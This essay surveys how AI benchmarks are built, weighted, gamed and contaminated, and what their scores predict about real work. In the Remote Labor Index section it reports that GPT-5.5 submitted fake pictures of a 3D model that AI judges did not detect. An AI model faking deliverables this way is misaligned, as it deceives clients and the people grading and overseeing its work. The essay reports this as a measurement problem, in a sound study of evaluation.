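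METR has started to include tasks that software cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon of a working week applies to tasks with a checkable result.

### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is much simpler, a weighted average of scores on a set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs the models itself in one harness, so it has fewer gaps to fill and doesn't need to assume a logistic curve. It does have to decide how much each benchmark should count, and that can decide which model comes first. Suppose an index consisted of one knowledge test and one coding test:

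| | Knowledge | Coding | Index with equal weights | Index with 60% on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 71 | 70.8 |

Model B leads when the weights are equal, but Model A leads once knowledge counts for more than about 55%. A software company and a publisher could reasonably choose different weights.

A benchmark's effect on the ranking depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its stated weight. If two benchmarks each count for 10% of an index, one with scores from 20 to 80 affects the ranking far more than one on which every model scores between 90 and 92. GDPval gives models a chess-style rating instead of a percentage, so anyone combining it with percentage scores must also decide how many rating points equal one percentage point, which amounts to choosing another weight.

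Fitted scales also have weights, though the weights are harder to see. Ho and colleagues minimised the error over all their scores, so subjects with more benchmarks and reported results have more influence on a model's estimated capability. METR's time horizon gives nearly all the weight to software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Because benchmark scores correlate strongly, almost any sensible weights would rank the best models of 2026 above the best of 2023. The choice of weights matters most for models with similar scores, such as the current leaders. A buyer choosing between those would do better to compare their separate scores on the kind of work it needs done.

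## What scores predict outside the test

A company might choose a coding model because it scores 80% on a benchmark and its rival scores 70%. The company could be assuming that the model will solve about 80% of the company's own problems, or only that it will solve more of them than the rival. The second assumption is weaker and often holds when the first fails. It is enough for choosing between the models, but not for estimating how much of a programmer's work the model could do.

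### New photographs for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested both claims in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using the rebuilt image test sets that Barocas and colleagues describe. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website as the originals at around the same time, and had online workers check the labels under the same instructions. Models had one guess per image instead of the contest's five. The accuracy of the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the 10,000 new images, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th both times, and the old leader dropped only to third, with the same rounded score as the new leader.

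A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better model's lead grows slightly, from 10 points to about 11.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop, and their evidence best supported the one that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had gathered, the models' scores almost exactly matched the originals. Luck in the choice of images could account for only about a point. If researchers had fitted their models to the old images through years of trial and error, the newest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose less than older ones.

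The new images were harder for models but barely harder for people. *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* compares models and people on the old and new images, using labels that allow several right answers per image. Models still lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on the new images, while two of the people lost 0.9 and 0.7. A model that barely matched those two people on the old images would have trailed them on the new ones.

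Model rankings have survived much bigger changes in the test data. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet only in size and number of categories. Its creators picked the images from a noisy web crawl by their captions alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that six well-known learning methods brought similar improvements on both datasets and ranked in the same order.

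ImageNet scores eventually became less informative about the strongest models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores under the original labels and a new, more careful set. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the models, but less consistently among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Once a model reaches that level, it can gain on the old test by reproducing its labelling mistakes.

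### Why rankings are less stable for language models

The ImageNot result supports Moritz Hardt's conclusion in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that rankings are more reliable than scores. (Hardt co-created ImageNot.) The argument is weaker for language models. Researchers who competed on ImageNet mostly trained on the same images, so a better result pointed to a better method. Language models have no shared training set, so a higher rank may reflect only more training on material like the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt think such training could explain why some model families seem better than others.

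Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks agreed on 76% of pairs and disagreed on 24%. (This is no worse than the agreement behind the general factor. If scores follow a normal distribution, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.73.)

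The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice examples before testing it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau reached 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. It is most useful to a company that plans to train a model further for its own task. Most buyers use a model without training it further, so they don't benefit from potential that only more training would bring out. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept in a later version of the paper that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy.

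When a leaderboard combines several tests, adding a weak model can change the order at the top, a problem Hardt traces to the theory of voting. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's place on two tests. Model A beats B on the first test and B beats A on the second, so they tie. Then someone adds model C, which comes last on the first test but lands between B and A on the second. A's places are now first and third, and B's are second and first, so B leads although neither model has changed.

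Rankings also carry over better to some subjects than to others. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares how 29 models rank on Swedish tests and on stand-ins for those tests drawn from MMLU. Tau was 0.89 for a Swedish exam made up mostly of science and medicine, but 0.51 for a set of questions about Sweden, mostly cultural trivia.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench scores a repair by running software tests, but in a real project, maintainers also decide whether to accept the change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

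They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The projects would not have accepted roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

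Part of the gap comes from code quality, which the tests do not check. Maintainers turned down some repairs because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other repairs broke something else or failed to fix the bug, which the tests should have caught. This made the ranking of models less reliable, as well as their scores. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of repairs that passed the tests, 61 and 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

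The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas a person normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the test score does not capture.

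### Timing developers with and without AI

Even acceptable code may not save anyone time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers listed real work they wanted to do on their own open-source projects, in pieces of about two hours, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each piece. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

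change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

Missing context is a likely cause. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A task description leaves out much of what a developer learns in five years. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, but warn that many of these are specific to the study's setting.

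Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time on self-contained tasks. In one, which found a 56% speedup, developers had to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see. That is close to a benchmark task, and the models' abilities did carry over to it.

The slowdown has probably reversed since. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

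The true time savings were probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of METR's trial for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made developers less willing to work without AI. METR is now redesigning the study, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing.

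Estimates from ordinary work have the opposite bias. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a judge model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff would have taken by hand. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. In a similar analysis, Epoch AI explains that such estimates can overstate the savings because engineers would not have built all the same things without AI. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes might never have made it if it had taken a day.

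### Medical advice from chatbots

The University of Oxford led a trial that compared what models know with how much they help people who use them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, then asked 1,298 people in the UK what they would do and why. They randomly assigned each person either one of three chatbots or whatever help they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

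When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the people without a chatbot, but were worse at naming a relevant condition.

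The conversations show where the information was lost:

| | Model names a relevant condition when tested alone | Model mentions one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. The rest came when people had to use the advice. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions people chose were not much more likely to be right. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told that it was an emergency.

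The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Across models and scenarios, these scores were largely uncorrelated with users' success rates, and scores above 80% sometimes went with success rates below 20%. The trial included only three models, however, so it cannot show whether exam scores would rank a wider range of chatbots correctly. All three are also now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, a skill that multiple-choice questions do not test.

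When simulated patients replaced the participants, they did better than the real people had, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones. Caban describes a similar comparison on τ-bench, the customer-service test. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

### Tests built from paid work

Some designers try to narrow the gap between test and use by taking tasks from people's jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of this kind, which covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. Giving the models more context improved their results, which suggests that missing context also holds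 models back in ordinary use.

On the Remote Labor Index, which came out at about the same time, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers, including the client's instructions and the finished work. The projects include architecture, video production and product design, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the contrast with GDPval to the fact that GDPval tests particular tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while the Remote Labor Index requires whole projects. Both benchmarks consist of realistic paid work, so a reader can't interpret a score from that description alone.

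People judge whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least equal to the freelancer's version. The team had tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional. The client standard covers the kind of quality that SWE-bench's tests miss.

Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents results for three newer models, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists as 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Models that had improved on other benchmarks had also improved at work that clients pay for.

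Part of the rise came from a better harness, in which a second agent plays a demanding client and sends the work back for changes. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models could spend $50, and that it attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. METR's time horizons depend on the rule that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but that rule did not hold for these projects.

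The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI. According to 新智元, the AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it got from human judges, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Hardt's distinction applies here too. Someone choosing between the agents could have used the AI judges' ranking, but their scores would have badly misled someone forecasting the effect on freelancers.

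The score of 16.1% is a share of projects, not of the money paid for them. The median project cost $200 and the average $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total cost. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that involves dealing with other people and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they would not take even a very high score as proof that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer, for example, often has to find out what the client wants before there are any instructions to follow.

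## How benchmarks come to direct research and model training

Researchers and companies work hard to raise benchmark scores because other people reward them for it, even though a score is only a rough guide to how useful a model will be. This effort changes what the score means. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people gain something by improving it.

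Suppose a team has ten weeks to improve a coding model. A week spent on the model's general ability adds one point to its benchmark score and makes it more useful to customers. A week spent training the model on the benchmark's style of task adds two points, but customers notice no difference. If the team's bonuses depend on the score, the team will spend all ten weeks on the benchmark's style of task and gain 20 points. A rival that worked on general ability will have gained only 10, so a buyer who compares the scores may well choose the worse model.

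If practice had added only half a point a week, the same team with the same bonuses would have worked on general ability instead. The harm therefore depends on whether the fastest way to raise the score also improves the model.

### How a test becomes a target

Grant money was the first reward for high benchmark scores. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research through interviews, archives and publication data. It describes how Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed in 1985 that research groups compete for the highest accuracy on unseen data. The winner would get the grant, and every competitor would have to share its methods.

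As benchmarks spread to other fields, publication became the main reward for high scores. Moritz Hardt's "iron rule" of machine learning, as Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise it, is that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. Koch and Peterson go further and write that a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major venues. They base this on history and interviews and did not count accepted and rejected papers. Taken literally, their claim is too strong, since the large conference NeurIPS has opened a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks.

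The way papers report results also changed. Early machine-learning papers often included a *learning curve*, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods could get credit for learning from little data. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these plots, with each paper's own winning scores printed in bold.

Companies publish similar tables when they release a model. Once a benchmark is in the tables, it can stay there for years, as BBQ has despite doubts about whether its accuracy score measures bias. A developer can also fund a benchmark and later cite its model's score on it. In December 2024, OpenAI advertised its model o3 using its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which Epoch AI created, and that the two had agreed to keep their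 partnership secret until the release.

The evidence that customers and investors respond to scores is weaker. Branford and Kraft write that the winners gain downloads, citations and trust, but they rely on reported cases and do not measure how much a higher score helps. Hardt mentions in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that news of an underdog's success on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets. The underdog was presumably the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. Investors were also reacting to how cheaply DeepSeek said it had trained its model, so the episode doesn't show how much the scores mattered.

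Evidence about what happens inside the companies comes mainly from testimony. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers understand how to do it much better than they understand how to create meaningful tests for the most advanced models. If this is right, it would help explain why a manager would give a team an existing benchmark as its goal. But this is one practitioner's judgment, not a record of the goals that companies set.

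The last step is to train the model on similar tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A *training environment* supplies the tasks, tools and grader. An agent benchmark has the same parts, so a company that wants a higher score on SWE-bench can build or buy thousands of other bug reports with software tests and train its model on them. This is called *training on the test task*, and it differs from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions or answers get into the training data.

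Branford and Kraft report that people commonly assume developers choose training examples to resemble SWE-bench, but confirming this would require the companies' purchasing and training records. There is much better evidence that this kind of training can affect results, because benchmarks ranked open models far more similarly once every model had received the same training of this kind.

### Concentration on a few datasets

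If researchers need a high score on a test that reviewers recognise, they should tend to gather around a few well-known datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for this in Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. They grouped 26,691 papers into 133 research communities, such as face recognition and image generation, and calculated a *Gini coefficient* for each. Economists use this number to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally a community uses its datasets:

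G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here *n* is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times the community used dataset *i*, and x̄ is the average of these counts. The formula gives 0 if every dataset is equally popular. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples, so that it reaches 1 if all the papers use a single dataset.

If a community uses one of its four datasets 70 times and the others 10 times each, the average is 25. Six of the ordered pairs differ by 60 and the rest by 0, so G is 360/800, or 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60. The median for the real communities in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for each community's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where even its direction depended somewhat on the statistical method.

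Just twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace. Many researchers also borrowed datasets made for another purpose. In the median community, 57.8% of papers used a borrowed dataset, and only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. A popular dataset can therefore influence research on problems its creators did not have in mind.

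*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports a similar concentration. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% matched the other 95%. Both studies relied on Papers With Code, where volunteers contributed much of the data, so the two are not independent.

Concentration can also have good causes. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers have to work on the same benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good, and that only a few institutions can afford to build a large dataset or have access to material such as medical records. Their data are consistent with the theory that the rewards for high scores draw researchers to the same tests, but don't establish it. The data also end in 2020, before most developers had turned to general language models.

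### When the choice of tests decides the winner

Concentration on a few popular tests matters more if a different set would have produced a different winner. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined this in *The Benchmark Lottery* using SuperGLUE, the successor to the language benchmark GLUE. A model's SuperGLUE score is its average across eight tasks. They re-ranked 55 models using smaller selections of those tasks.

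There are 70 ways to choose four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, and six different models came first across these selections. The order of the top three models was even less stable, differing across nearly 60 of the 70 selections. A model that came second on SuperGLUE might have come first if the benchmark's designers had picked other tasks.

The result has limits. At least 49 of the 55 models never came first, so the choice of tasks could not put just any model first. Many of the models were also variations on the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their scores were probably close, and luck or small differences between tasks can easily reorder models that are almost equally good.

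Even a lucky win can have lasting effects. Dehghani and colleagues argue that once a method looks best, more people work on it, tune it and adapt it to new uses, which improves it further. A year later it may really be the best method, and nobody will know what the runner-up would have achieved with the same work. The way benchmarks combine tasks also influences which methods get this attention. An average favours a method that does fairly well on every task over one that is excellent at a single task and poor at the rest, though some users need only that task.

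Having no standard benchmark can be worse than having one. Dehghani and colleagues describe the field of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, where researchers have more freedom to choose datasets and test settings and can pick ones that suit their method. A fixed benchmark may still favor some methods by chance, but at least every competitor faces the same test.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) chooses datasets more systematically, using an algorithm to search for a small set that ranks models as a larger collection would. Testing then takes less work and the small set is less arbitrary, although someone still has to choose the larger collection.

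### Why guessing pays

The scoring rule can also reward behaviour that nobody wants. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

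Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score from answering becomes

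p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, an answer given with 70% confidence earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should say that it doesn't know. At 80% confidence it earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. The threshold is 75%.

| Points for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% confidence |
| −1 | 50% |
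| −3 | 75% |
| −9 | 90% |

To set a threshold *t*, a designer can turn the formula round and use a penalty of t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

The scoring rule can change which model wins. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100, and their best guess on the other 40 is right a quarter of the time. Model A answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A leaderboard would put B first, although the models differ only in whether they guess. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, A would still score 60 and B would score −20.

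Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to mark responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still favour a fair answer with some falsehoods over one that admits ignorance.

This is why Kalai and colleagues do not expect a new hallucination test to solve the problem. One extra test can fix a habit that other benchmarks don't reward, such as starting too many responses with "Certainly". But if a developer trains its model to guess less, the model's score rises on the hallucination test and falls on nearly every other benchmark in the release table.

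"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state in their instructions how confident a model should be before answering. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often declines to answer will do best when the penalty is high, and one that usually guesses will do best when it is low. Stating the threshold lets a single model adapt its answers to either penalty. Some human exams have announced penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

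Penalties would make errors in the answer key lower scores more, though. Under the usual scoring, a model that correctly answers a question whose key is wrong loses 1 point. With a penalty of 3, it loses 4, because it gets −3 instead of 1. On Humanity's Last Exam, if 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a penalty of 3 would cut the score of someone who knew every answer from about 85% to about 38%. Designers would have to correct their answer keys before adding penalties.

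The arithmetic proves that the usual rule rewards guessing, but whether models guess because of that reward depends on how developers train them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models earned some reward in training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. So the rule used in training can change how often a model guesses, but the experiments do not show that companies take their training rules from public benchmarks.

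Hallucinations also have a cause that precedes any benchmark. Models first learn to imitate a huge collection of text, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one from the others. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this first stage. Later training can reduce these errors, and their argument about benchmarks addresses why it hasn't removed them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

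The guessing rates from Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test don't show why a model guesses either. A high rate could come from training aimed at accuracy scores, from the model's poor estimates of whether its answers are correct, or from a developer's decision that customers prefer an attempt to a refusal. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to train copies of the same model under different scoring rules and compare them, as in the experiments with rewards for "I don't know".

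### Has competition narrowed research?

Koch and Peterson call today's AI research a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. Their main evidence is an estimate of the number of papers on different machine-learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Papers on deep learning surged in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The number of papers on other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field fell sharply.

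Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet's design as nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but enlarged from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. Researchers concluded that larger networks and more data raised scores. If a career depends on record scores, it is safest to make small improvements to the current best model. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the easiest option because it guaranteed some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs were unpredictable.

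Accuracy scores don't measure other qualities that scientists value. For example, some older methods were easier to explain or needed less data and electricity. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should judge research by its ideas and by experiments designed to test them, rather than by small gains on a leaderboard.

In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech at NeurIPS to compare deep learning to alchemy, complaining that researchers no longer understood why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, publicly replied that ignoring a method that works because nobody has a theory of it yet is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

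Benchmarks have also helped unpopular ideas gain acceptance. In DARPA's 1987 speech contest, BBN entered a statistical program, a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". It narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's program, which relied on hand-written rules, and won clearly the next year. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning was stigmatized too, until a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood changed people's minds. He thinks that without ImageNet this change might have taken many more years, or might not have happened yet.

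Benchmarks replaced a system in which an outsider with a better method had little chance. Through the 1970s and 1980s, DARPA gave large grants to a small circle of researchers at a few universities. According to a history cited by Koch and Peterson, the managers of one DARPA programme lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked and how the other grant-holders reacted. A public test set lets outsiders prove themselves, although the cost of training large models has since made it harder for them to compete.

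Koch and Peterson accept much of this defence. They write that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it gave up control of its own goals. They also say that benchmarks were only one cause of the monoculture. Graphics chips, huge datasets and money from large technology companies also favoured deep learning. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. The neglected methods may also have lost ground because they worked less well.

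Protein research is an example of both the gain and the loss. Since 1994, biologists have held a contest called CASP to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperformed all earlier methods, and two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining how a protein folds into it. The contest measured predictions and led to better ones, but biologists who want that explanation still have to look for it.

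We can't measure how much the monoculture held back AI research, because nobody can rerun the field's history without benchmarks. The record suggests that competition is good for choosing between existing methods but less suited to sustaining a method that isn't winning yet. Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s because they were slow and hard to train, but a small group of researchers kept working on them. If they had all switched to whatever topped the leaderboards, AlexNet might not have existed to win the ImageNet competition in 2012.

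## How scores rise faster than ability

Training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark can raise its score without making it more useful. Scores can also rise because the test questions got into the model's training data, or because the developer submitted many versions of a model and published only the best result. All of this can happen without anyone intending to cheat, and each cause needs a different correction.

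### How test questions get into training data

Most benchmarks are public files on the web, so the software that collects training text for language models can easily pick them up. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that questions also spread through blog posts, teaching materials and the question-and-answer collections used to train chatbots. Some developers deliberately add the questions to their training data to score higher. Keeping the questions private helps only partly. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), a model can also learn them indirectly, for example by training on another model's output.

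Contamination happens even to developers who try to prevent it. The makers of Olmo 3, a model whose training data anyone can download, filter that data for copies of test questions. Yet Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the logic test ZebraLogic in the data, word for word (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. Companies that keep their training data secret may have made similar mistakes that outsiders can't find.

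### Looking for contamination

Anyone with the training data can search it for passages that match the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 by looking for shared runs of 13 words. Such a search misses reworded copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even if they were worded differently. One question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data contained a function that does the same thing in different code. The team tried the published filters of Anthropic, OpenAI and Olmo on matches like this, and none removed more than about 6.5%.

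Every MBPP exercise had at least one such match, as did 76% of a harder set of problems from the contest site Codeforces. But flattening a list is a standard programming exercise, so it is debatable whether a match like that is contamination or just practice.

Some developers now search for similar meaning as well as similar wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks this way.

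To find out whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, outsiders usually have to examine the model rather than its training data. A *membership test* checks whether a language model gives unusually high probability to the words of a test question. If it does, the model may have trained on the question, or the question may just be predictable. Further training can also hide the evidence. Benchmark creators can get clearer evidence by putting a unique random string in their files, because a model that reproduces the string must have trained on a text containing it. The string doesn't help if the model learned the questions from a blog post that left it out.

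Another way to detect contamination is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that some commercial models could do this, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question. The same work cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works consistently across all types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

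Researchers can also rewrite the test and see whether scores fall. An early example was GSM1k, a new replica of the school arithmetic test GSM8K. But rewriting can make questions harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, report that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test. They therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from the suspect model's drop.

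They checked this correction on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It flagged six of the eight models trained on the original test, and neither of the two trained only on permitted practice questions. It missed all eight models trained on the reworded test, because they had memorised the version that was supposed to be new. A third set of questions, written from scratch, revealed the contamination in those eight models.

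### How much leaked questions raise scores

A model's score can depend on how often the test questions appeared in its training text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test, which shows that the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, though, and a bigger one might have learned more from the same text.

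Random sampling also weakened the effect of memorisation. At a temperature of 0, the models reliably reproduced memorised solutions. At a temperature of 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word could make the model depart from the memorised text. The effect was greater for long solutions than for short ones.

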